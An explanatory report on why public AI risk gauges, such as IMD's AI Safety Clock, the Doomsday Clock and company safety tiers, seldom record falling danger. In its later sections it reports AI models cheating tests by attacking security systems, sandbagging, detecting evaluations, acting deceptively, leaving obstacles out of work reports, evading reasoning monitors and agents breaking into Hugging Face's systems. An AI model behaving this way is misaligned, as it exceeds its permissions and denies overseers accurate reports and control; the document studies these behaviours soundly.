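# Why public AI risk gauges rarely move downward, and what that costs

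## What is a public AI risk gauge, and what counts as a downward move?

The AI Safety Clock shows how close IMD, a Swiss business school, judges the world to be to losing control of advanced AI. Midnight represents the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", IMD's name for AI systems that act without human oversight and could do great harm, becomes a danger to humanity. IMD launched the clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight. By September 2026, it had moved the hands four times, each time closer to midnight. The latest move, announced in March 2026, set the clock at 18 minutes to midnight (IMD, 2026).

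A public AI risk gauge is any repeatedly published signal that places the danger from AI on a scale. Its value on a given date is a reading. IMD (2025) calls its clock a "metaphorical risk gauge" and a signal of trends, not a prediction of dates or events. Other gauges include company safety tiers, ratings in words, letter grades and percentages, and most of their recorded changes have also been towards greater danger. An upward move means greater danger, whichever way the numbers run, so a clock that goes from 29 to 18 minutes before midnight has moved up. A downward move means less danger, as when a company's safety grade improves from D to C.

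### The parts of a gauge, and the kinds in use

Four things define a gauge: what it measures, its scale, who sets it, and what a reading triggers. According to IMD's *AI Safety Clock* page, the clock tracks three properties of AI systems: sophistication (how well they reason), autonomy (how far they work without people) and execution (how much they can do in the physical world, including with infrastructure and weapons). It also covers regulation and AI companies' safety policies. The scale is minutes to midnight. IMD's researchers set the hands using expert opinion and a proprietary dashboard that monitors more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, so outsiders cannot recompute the result. A reading triggers no action, and IMD says it wants to inform discussion and does not want to dictate policy.

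Company tiers determine which safeguards an AI model must have. Several AI companies publish a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become due, and a tier is a named step in the framework. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only if a package of safeguards called ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level") was in place. A model far enough below every threshold could stay on the lighter ASL-2 safeguards. A company that lowers a model's tier therefore removes protections from a product, whereas IMD can move its clock back with an announcement.

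Company risk ratings describe the overall risk, after counting safeguards, in words such as "very low" or "low". Annual expert statements, such as the one the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists issues when it sets its Doomsday Clock, give a panel's view in prose. Graded indexes, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, give companies marks for their safety practices. Probability forecasts put a percentage on a stated event and may come from a single expert, a survey or a forecasting platform.

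### Four quantities called "risk"

What these gauges measure varies more than their common vocabulary suggests. At least four different quantities go by the name of AI risk.

The capability of the strongest model is what that model could do, for a malicious user or on its own account, if nothing held it back. Tiers mostly depend on this capability. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 placed the model above the threshold for meaningfully helping someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but below the next threshold, for replacing the rare experts needed to make a new kind. The result also depends on which models are counted, since a gauge that covers only released models would leave out a stronger internal one. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026)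 reported that the company had an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best product and had no plan to release it.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are taken into account. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to assess it for every threat it tracks. Two products with the same capability can have different residual risk. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Any difference in their risk of misuse comes from the safeguards and from who has access.

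A rating of residual risk summarizes a lot of reasoning in a word or two. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, assesses the danger that the model itself misbehaves by separating the chance that it attempts a harmful action from the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the company's August 2026 assessment sorts misalignment (a model acting against its makers' intentions) into known and unknown forms. For each form, Anthropic multiplies three terms, which amount to how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the countermeasures are to fail. The first term is high for the known forms because Anthropic has already observed them, so the product is low only because the company judges the other two terms to be low.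 A change in any of the three could change the final rating, and readers could not tell from the rating alone which one had changed.

The hazard rate is the chance that a harmful event happens in the next unit of time, say a year, given that it has not happened yet. It belongs to the world as a whole and so takes in every developer, including those with the weakest safeguards. The chance of eventual catastrophe adds up the hazard over all the years to come. If the hazard rates in successive years are h₁, h₂ and so on, the chance of at least one catastrophe within T years is

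1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T).

Public statements often blur these last two quantities. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger as putting the odds that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Spread evenly over ten years, 10 percent is a hazard rate of about 1.05 percent a year, though few people who hold such views expect the danger to be even. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50 percent chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, but sets no deadline, so we can't derive a hazard rate from it. One person could consistently hold both estimates, even though the second looks five times as alarming, because only the first is limited to a decade.

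These quantities can move in different directions. Suppose an older model, without safeguards, would give effective help to 20 of every 100 people who tried to misuse it, and its safeguards stop half of those, so ten get through. Its successor would help 60 of every 100, but better safeguards stop 95 percent of them, so three get through. Capability has tripled, while residual risk has fallen by more than two-thirds, so a tier should go up and a risk rating should come down. The world's hazard rate could still rise if a rival released an equally strong model with poor safeguards. A six-month halt to all AI training might cut this year's hazard but leave the eventual chance unchanged if the same systems arrived half a year later with the same defects.

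Better alignment and monitoring do not always lower the overall risk. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview described it as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released and noted that monitoring had improved since the previous one. But the model was also much more capable, and people used it with less supervision. Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

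### Four ways a reading can come down

A lower reading is evidence of a safer world only if the risk itself has fallen. The classic example is the Doomsday Clock in 1991. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the hands back to 17 minutes to midnight, the farthest they have ever been, after the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to cut their nuclear arsenals. The treaty was a change outside the gauge that anyone could check.

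A reading can also come down because someone corrects an earlier one that was too high. The risk is then lower than people had thought, but it hasn't fallen. The best recent example of a correction at an AI company went the other way. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company retroactively worsened its assessment for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap it had overlooked in the classifiers (automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests). The disclosure didn't add any danger, but accounted for danger during the gap that the earlier reading had left out.

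Corrections include lifting a precautionary designation, which is a higher tier or rating that a company adopts because it cannot rule out a danger but has not shown that it exists. Some recent upward moves were at least partly precautionary. Anthropic's September 2026 system card attributes the change in its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. If later work resolved that uncertainty and the rating returned to "very low", the change would reflect what Anthropic had learned, and the models themselves might be the same.

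The rules or the scale can also change, and Anthropic's policy changelog records several such changes. Until October 2024, a model that reached a set level of "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy itself and keep going without human help, automatically triggered higher safety standards. Since then, the same result has prompted further testing and faster preparation of safeguards. In July 2026, the company revised its threshold for automated research so that it would not count as crossed if overall AI progress were steady or slowing, even if the company estimated that progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists two thresholds redefined since the previous report, so "not crossed" does not mean quite the same thing in both reports for those thresholds.

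Such changes can be sensible. Anthropic's reason for the 2024 change was that the abilities in question, at the levels it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 protection, so the company was correcting a mistake as well as changing its rules. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company has learned something or just wants looser rules, because it would publish much the same explanation in either case. But they can check whether the same model would get a different reading under the old text.

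Forecasts with a fixed end date produce a similar effect without any edit. For example, a forecast made at the end of 2026 might give a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by the end of 2036, with the risk spread evenly over those years. If nothing happens, the figure drops to about 5 percent by the end of 2031 because half of the window has passed, even though each remaining year is as dangerous as each year before. A forecast that always looks ten years ahead does not have this problem.

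Finally, an institution can retire a gauge or part of one. Earlier editions of Anthropic's policy defined AI Safety Levels by lists of required controls. The 2026 edition keeps the term only for safeguards on existing models, and for future capabilities it describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make. Anthropic says it made the change because fixed lists had proved too rigid. The upper steps of the old scale no longer exist, so the lack of a reading on them is not evidence of higher or lower danger.

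### Which gauges could fall at all

The Doomsday Clock can move in both directions. ITWeb, a technology news site, repeats Wikipedia's count of eight moves away from midnight and 18 towards it since 1947. The AI Safety Clock can also move back in principle. Michael Wade, who directs the IMD centre behind it, says on the clock's page that effective regulation could slow its progress or "even reverse" it. The design makes this difficult because sophistication, autonomy and execution are all abilities, and developers rarely lose an ability they have gained. Any move away from midnight therefore has to come from regulation and company policy. At the end of its March 2026 announcement, IMD considers whether the clock will stabilise or move closer to midnight, but not whether it could move back.

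Tiers tied to capability come closest to moving only upward. A company can give a weaker model a lower tier, as Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed, but the tier of its strongest model will come down only if the company withdraws that model, finds in new tests that it is less capable than previously thought, or changes the threshold. Under its current policy, Anthropic also promises that protections for the most basic weapons threshold will remain at least as robust over time. The capability of the strongest model does tend to rise, so this is not a flaw in a gauge of capability.

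Ratings of residual risk are the company gauges best suited to moving downward, because safeguards can improve faster than capability, as in the invented example above. Anthropic's policy calls for a new Risk Report every three to six months, which gives the company regular chances to report a fall. But the scale is coarse. The April 2026 verdict on Claude Mythos Preview recorded a rise within the single step "very low", and a fall within a step would be just as easy to miss. A low rating also depends on being able to rule out certain capabilities, and better safeguards alone do not remove that difficulty. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult".

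Annual statements have no fixed scale, so their writers can report improvement, but readers may disagree about whether a statement does so. Graded indexes can move up or down with each edition. But they grade companies' conduct, so every grade could improve in a year when more capable models raised the hazard rate.

Probability forecasts have the fewest built-in obstacles to moving down, because a forecaster can name a smaller number at any time. How much a safe year should lower the number depends on the question. Someone who puts the chance of eventual catastrophe at 50 percent, with one percentage point of that falling in this year, should come down only to about 49.5 percent if the year passes safely and they learn nothing else. A larger drop would require evidence about the years ahead.

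## How have the clocks and annual statements moved?

The AI Safety Clock has only ever moved towards midnight. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists last moved the Doomsday Clock away from midnight in 2010, well before it began citing AI among its reasons. Most of the publicly recorded improvements specific to AI appear in rankings and company grades.

### The AI Safety Clock

When IMD (2024) launched the clock, its director Michael Wade said the world was moving from medium to high risk. The table lists every reading since then, with the main reasons IMD published at the time.

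| Date | Minutes to midnight | Direction | IMD's main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Starting value | Rapid advances in language models, early AI agents, little physical impact so far |
| 18 December 2024 | 26 | Up | Open-source models, AI agents, ties between AI companies and the military |
| 25 February 2025 | 24 | Up | Cheap open-source models such as China's DeepSeek, more agents, US deregulation |
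| 19 September 2025 | 20 | Up | GPT-5, agents in large companies, AI in weapons |
| 16 March 2026 | 18 | Up | Four leading models in 25 days, agents in mainstream products, US military strategy |

IMD's page still showed 18 minutes on 5 September 2026, and IMD does not appear to have moved the hands since.

IMD's clock has only ever moved forward, but it has slowed. IMD described the four-minute move of September 2025 as the largest since the launch, but that move covered almost seven months. The hands advanced by about a minute a month up to February 2025, then by about 0.6 of a minute a month up to September, and by a third of a minute a month between then and March 2026. They slowed during a period in which, by IMD's own account, AI companies were releasing models at a relentless pace.

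IMD (2024) noted in its first update that the clock runs from 11 pm to midnight, so the hands could move back 42 minutes from their current position. Lack of room therefore does not explain why the hands haven't moved back.

IMD's researchers track technology in categories such as language models, chips, agents, robotics, weapons and critical infrastructure. IMD has not published weights for these categories or for the regulation it balances against them.

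IMD explains why it tracks sophistication, autonomy and execution together. A sophisticated system that can also act alone could find a weakness in a financial market and exploit it before anyone noticed. But IMD thinks even such a system poses limited risk if it cannot carry out its plans in the world. This suggests that the clock could move back without weaker models if governments and companies took AI out of weapons or power grids. Instead, they have been putting more of it in, and each time IMD has counted that as a reason to move the clock forward.

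The updates include material that has little to do with loss of control. In March 2026, IMD covered job cuts at the payments company Block, China's share of humanoid robot sales and the exposure of women's jobs to automation, alongside a war-game study in which AI models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. It also reported encouraging developments, including new tools for tracing a model's output to its training data and a US government initiative on standards for AI agents, but readers cannot tell how much any item in the update counted.

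IMD also said that before the next move it would watch for long-term planning by leading models, coordination between AI systems, a larger role for AI in military decisions, and fully autonomous agents that run continuously across organisations with little oversight. All of these would push the clock forward.

### What happened when the EU began to enforce its AI law

The European Union's AI Act has provided one partial test of Wade's statement that effective regulation could slow or even reverse the clock. At the launch, IMD listed the Act among the promising efforts but cautioned that regulation is only as effective as its implementation. By March 2026 implementation had begun, but IMD still moved the clock two minutes closer to midnight. In the same announcement, IMD reported that bans on practices such as social scoring had become enforceable in all 27 member states, with fines of up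 to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's global revenue, and that Finland had become the first member state with full enforcement powers.

This does not refute Wade, because a reading is a net judgement and IMD saw other governments and companies going the opposite way. President Trump had signed an order in December 2025 to stop US states from regulating AI, and Anthropic had adopted more flexible, nonbinding safety commitments. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it could hardly offset the increased danger from military use, which was one of IMD's main reasons for the move.

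The European law may even have slowed the clock. The March move of two minutes was half the size of the previous one, over a slightly shorter period. It could reflect three minutes forward for technology and one back for regulation, or two forward for technology and none back for regulation. IMD publishes only the total, so readers can't tell whether regulation has ever reduced a move.

### The Doomsday Clock's eight backward moves

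The Bulletin first set its clock in 1947, at seven minutes to midnight. It has since moved the hands forward 19 times and back eight times. (Some sources still give 18 forward moves, which leaves out January 2026.) Through the end of 1991, it had moved them seven times in each direction. Since then it has moved them forward 12 times and back once.

The backward moves were also larger, averaging almost four minutes, compared with just under two for the forward moves, partly because the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has recently used seconds. The reasons in the table below come from the Bulletin's own history of the settings, *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

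| Year | Minutes to midnight | What prompted the move |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2 to 7 | The superpowers avoided direct confrontation, and their scientists worked together |
| 1963 | 7 to 12 | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1969 | 7 to 10 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 1972 | 10 to 12 | US–Soviet treaties on missile launchers and missile defences |
| 1988 | 3 to 6 | Treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles |
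| 1990 | 6 to 10 | Fall of the Berlin Wall and revolutions in Eastern Europe |
| 1991 | 10 to 17 | Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), and bombers and missiles taken off alert |
| 2010 | 5 to 6 | Climate pledges at Copenhagen and new US–Russian arms talks |

Six of the eight backward moves followed agreements between governments. The Bulletin moved the hands back even though it recorded gaps in some of these agreements. The 1963 treaty left underground nuclear tests legal, Israel, India and Pakistan refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the 1972 treaties left each superpower with thousands of warheads aimed at the other.

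By that standard, the EU's AI Act might have justified moving the AI Safety Clock back a minute or two. But the comparison is limited because the nuclear treaties bound the states that held most of the weapons, while the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based, have no comparable agreement on AI.

Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin editor who set the clock until his death in 1973, wanted it to show basic changes in the level of danger, not the ups and downs of the power struggle. It has never measured the danger of a particular week. The hands stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, and their next move, in 1963, was away from midnight. Rabinowitch moved the clock back four times and forward three, while the boards that succeeded him have moved it back four times and forward 16. Their period includes both the end of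 the Cold War and the widening of the clock's scope to climate change and new technologies.

The 1991 move is the largest in either direction. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explained it in a December editorial, reprinted as *A new era* (2023). Besides the START treaty, the editorial cited the fact that the United States and the Soviet Union had each unilaterally taken most of their missiles and bombers off hair-trigger alert. The Bulletin says its directors argued vigorously over how far back to move the hands. They settled on 17 minutes to midnight, which was outside the part of the clock face shown in the original design. The hands had stood at three minutes as late as 1987, so the directors had moved them back 14 minutes in three steps within about four years. In 1995, when more than 40,000 nuclear weapons remained and hopes of a large peace dividend had faded, the directors moved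 the hands forward to 14 minutes.

The 2010 move was much smaller, at one minute, and rested on weaker evidence. *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight*, an article from Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, cites it as proof that the clock can show progress. But most of the progress the Bulletin credited that year had not yet happened. Countries had agreed to limit warming to 2 degrees Celsius, and the United States and Russia were still negotiating a successor to START. The Bulletin moved the clock one minute closer to midnight again in 2012.

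The Bulletin's reasons for moving the clock forward have also changed. In 1949 and 1953 it was responding to new weapons. In 2015 it moved the hands from five minutes before midnight to three, largely because leaders had failed to act fast enough on climate change and nuclear arsenals, although it acknowledged modestly positive developments on climate. If a lack of progress is enough to move the clock forward, governments have to keep making progress just to hold it still. The Bulletin does not always apply the rule so strictly, and it left the hands in place in 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2024.

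### AI in the 2026 setting

In January 2026 the Bulletin moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, and AI and disinformation among the threats the Bulletin judged to have worsened.

In the technology section of *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' board discussed several risks from AI and was most concerned about its use in military command and control. It cited the head of US Strategic Command, who thought AI could conceivably become part of the systems that inform nuclear weapons decisions. The board warned that relying heavily on opaque systems could be seriously dangerous even if a human made the final choice. It also reported some researchers' concern that people could use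 AI to design new pathogens, and it expected AI to speed up the corruption of public information. But the board credited AI with important scientific discoveries, such as better predictions of protein structure.

The board noted that the effects of the EU's AI Act, the most substantial AI regulation to date, were beginning to unfold. It added that the US government and industry lobbyists were pressing the EU to delay or weaken the law. IMD treated the act much the same way two months later, and both institutions still moved their clocks forward.

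We don't know how many of the four seconds are due to AI, because the Bulletin gives one setting for all the threats it considers. A war or an arms treaty could move the clock in the opposite direction from AI risk. The Doomsday Clock shows that an institution can lower a warning about human extinction, but we can learn little from it about how AI risk in particular has changed.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has been more specific than IMD about what would reverse its clock. In the nuclear part of its 2026 statement, it asked the United States and Russia to keep to the central limits of New START, exchange data and begin talks on further arms control. It also wanted nuclear rivals to open channels for managing crises, and nuclear-armed states to promise not to resume explosive testing. Anyone can check whether governments have done these things. The next setting is due in January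 2027, according to Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026).

### Expert reviews, rankings and grades

The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of the evidence by about 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The panel published its first edition in January 2025, two shorter updates that autumn and a second edition in February 2026. The report gives no overall score, but most of the changes it described between editions were towards greater danger. For example, several developers had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The 2026 edition also found that models had become harder to trick into giving harmful answers, although users could still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into steps. The panel did not conclude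 that the overall risk had fallen.

In its annual *Global Risks Report*, the World Economic Forum ranks more than 30 risks by how severe the experts and leaders it surveys expect them to be over the next two years and the next ten. In the two-year ranking, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 29th in the 2024 edition, 31st in 2025 and 30th in 2026. In the ten-year ranking, it came sixth, sixth and fifth. Across the two rankings, AI moved up twice, moved down once and stayed the same once. The downward move is weak evidence that respondents became less worried about AI, because AI could also have dropped two places if they had become more worried about other risks, such as war or recession.

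The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has recorded far more improvement in its AI Safety Index, which grades companies from A to F. Of the six companies in both the December 2024 and July 2025 editions, five improved, including OpenAI, which went from D+ to C. The sixth, the Chinese company Zhipu, fell from D to F. Of the seven companies in both the July and December 2025 editions, four improved and three kept the same grade. Across the three editions, nine grades rose, one fell and three stayed the same.

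The institute wants to draw attention to AI risk, yet it has repeatedly published better grades for the companies it criticises. It scores each company separately against a list of practices, so a company can improve its grade by publishing a new safety policy. The institute changed its list of indicators between editions, so some companies may have gained from new marking as well as from better conduct. The best grade in any of the three editions was a C+.

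### What four moves can show

If IMD were equally likely to move its clock in either direction, all four moves would be forward by chance one time in sixteen. That is suggestive, but it doesn't meet the conventional one-in-twenty threshold. Even odds are also a poor assumption when AI capability has grown so fast.

Suppose instead that the evidence justified a forward move four times out of five, and that IMD followed the evidence. The chance of four forward moves in a row would then be 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. A clock that could never go back would produce the same record every time, so the record is only about 2.4 times as likely from that clock as from one that follows the evidence. On these assumptions, the chance of an unbroken run of forward moves falls below one in twenty only at 14 moves. IMD moved its clock about every four and a half months between launch and March 2026, and at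 that rate it would reach 14 moves in late 2029.

The Doomsday Clock has more data, and its record since 1991 looks far less like chance. If forward and backward moves were equally likely, at least 12 of 13 moves would be forward only about once in 585 tries. But 1991 was chosen as the starting point with knowledge of the record, and it comes just after the hands reached their farthest point from midnight.

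The moves are also not independent of each other, though both calculations treat them as if they were. The Bulletin's moves of 1988, 1990 and 1991 all reflected the end of the Cold War. IMD gave much the same reasons for all of its moves, chiefly the spread of AI agents and the growing military use of AI, so the four moves may amount to little more than one observation.

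## Can an AI company's danger tier be lowered?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could each lower a model's tier, because nothing in their safety frameworks forbids it. But the frameworks give no procedure for it, and none of the three companies appears to have publicly lowered the tier of a leading model after releasing it. The companies have sometimes loosened the requirements attached to a tier.

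### How a model gets its tier

In December 2026, the latest version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic listed was 3.4, which took effect in July. Two of the policy's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and a higher one for new kinds. The third, for sabotage, covers AI systems that could plausibly do irreversible damage because people rely on them heavily and give them access to sensitive assets. The fourth, for automated research, covers AI that can replace large teams of top researchers or dramatically speed up their work.

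Anthropic's experts test the models and discuss in a Risk Report whether any has crossed a threshold. A model past the known-weapons threshold gets the ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers, controls on which trusted users may bypass them, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

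The policy includes little about lowering a tier. For systems past the known-weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, though the specific measures may change. The company could still give lighter safeguards to a model that new tests placed below the threshold. Anthropic also promises to report noteworthy changes to the safeguards described in its Risk Reports, and to try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. The board can amend any of these promises after consulting the Trust, if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the change.

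OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model could create an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI first runs automated tests, and for each one it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies.

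High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development as well. The group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework's rules on thresholds do not cover how the group would withdraw a designation. OpenAI was still using the 2025 definition of Critical in September 2026, although *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that a new version was on the way.

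Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its third version of September 2025, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company sets an alert to go off before a model reaches one, so that it has time to prepare. If a model reaches a level that calls for safeguards on its release, the company writes a safety case arguing that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. One of its governance bodies must accept the case before general release. This framework has no procedure for withdrawing a designation either.

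All three companies can release a model at a high tier once they judge its safeguards good enough, so they seldom need to lower a tier to release a product.

### Why the top tier keeps rising

Tiers tend to rise with each flagship model, however good its safeguards are, because they follow capability. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, so that the result reflects what a determined attacker could get out of it. Stronger filters would therefore not change the tier.

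OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone may later find a better way to draw out its abilities. Suppose testers score the same model at 40, then 55, then 50. The lower bound is 55, the highest score so far. Further testing can raise it, but it could fall only if OpenAI found a flaw in the test that produced the 55, for example that the model had seen the answers in training.

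GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the first model the company placed at Critical, a higher tier than its earlier models, but it also had better safeguards than they did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited requests in tests of tricks for getting help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

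Those results may overstate Astra's improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the model as highly evaluation-aware, meaning that it often detects when it is being tested, and such a model may behave better in tests than in ordinary use. But even if the improvement was entirely real, OpenAI had no way to record it in its tiers.

A precautionary designation is also hard to reverse. Suppose a company designates any model that it thinks has more than a 5 percent chance of having crossed a threshold. It designates a new model because it estimates the chance at 30 percent. A year later, a careful study cuts the estimate to 10 percent. The model now seems only a third as likely to have crossed the threshold, but the tier stays the same because 10 percent is still above the company's 5 percent cutoff.

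### Three precautionary designations

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In its announcement, the company said it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, although it had done so for every previous model. It had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that the model had not.

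Anthropic had therefore said publicly how this designation could be reversed, but it doesn't appear to have reversed it. By September 2026, it was placing its newest model above the known-weapons threshold outright. We can't infer from this whether Opus 4 had crossed that threshold 16 months earlier, because the newer model was much more capable.

OpenAI made its first High designation in biology on 17 July 2025, for ChatGPT Agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company said it was treating the system as High as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI was firmer in the November 2026 system card quoted by Mowshowitz, where it determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both met the High threshold in biology and chemistry. This confirms the danger of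 the later models but doesn't settle whether the original designation of ChatGPT Agent was correct.

Astra's cybersecurity designation is the only one of the three that the company settled for the same model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Astra then scored perfectly on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because some of those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that could take control of a computer when the browser opened a file. On 1 September,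 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI confirmed one of the three precautionary designations, and stronger models came out before either company had said publicly whether the other two were needed. We can't tell from these cases how often such precautions turn out to be unnecessary. Once a company has a stronger model that needs the same safeguards, it has little reason to pay for new tests of the old one.

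Companies have a financial reason to want lower tiers. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring used about 20 percent more computing power. But the company could reduce that cost by making the monitoring more efficient, without arguing in public that a model was less dangerous than it had thought.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming its Critical designation, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's framework requires a halt to further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the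 safeguards, and restarted a large training run on 28 August.

### Models that received a lower tier

In October 2025, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, under ASL-2, while its older, larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were under ASL-3. Anthropic therefore did not apply ASL-3 to every model it released after activating the standard. But the release didn't lower a tier, since the larger models stayed on sale at ASL-3 and the previous Haiku had also been at ASL-2.

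OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) places two models in different tiers for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz quotes its finding that Astra reached High and Sol did not. Both models were Critical in cybersecurity. Astra was the first model to be rated Critical, so the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had been below that tier. A lower tier for the less capable of two models may therefore last only until its next version.

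Test scores can also fall without lowering a tier. Mowshowitz reports that the GPT-6.2 models did slightly worse on tests for High biological capability, but OpenAI kept them at High. He worried that the models might be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model sandbags, the company should find a way to overcome it or use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. That is sensible, but it means a lower score will not always count as evidence of less danger.

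The events around GPT-6.1 Astra look more like a reversal. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI continued work on other models in the generation. It published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

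OpenAI withheld one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and released another. This shows that the company will hold back a flagship model because of safety tests, at least for a few weeks. It does not show that a tier came down, because OpenAI shelved Astra over its behaviour, whereas the High and Critical tiers describe capability. The new model also had a higher tier in one area, self-improvement, where it was the first model OpenAI had released at High.

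GPT-6.2 Astra was also not clearly safer than GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model OpenAI had released. By OpenAI's account, it performed about as well on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that both GPT-6.2 models were easier to trick than before, and adjusted how the models handled high-risk requests. Anyone using releases as a risk gauge would have seen an improvement between September and November, but over that period the danger tier stayed the same for cybersecurity and rose for self-improvement.

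### Changing what a tier requires

A company can change what it does at a given tier without changing the tier, and sometimes it does more. Anthropic found its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 on automated research more subjective than it would like, so it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It had promised such a report for every leading model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, though its policy at the time required a similar analysis only for models past the threshold.

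On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which sets out the kinds of attacker the company must be able to stop from stealing a model. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, it activated ASL-3 for the first time.

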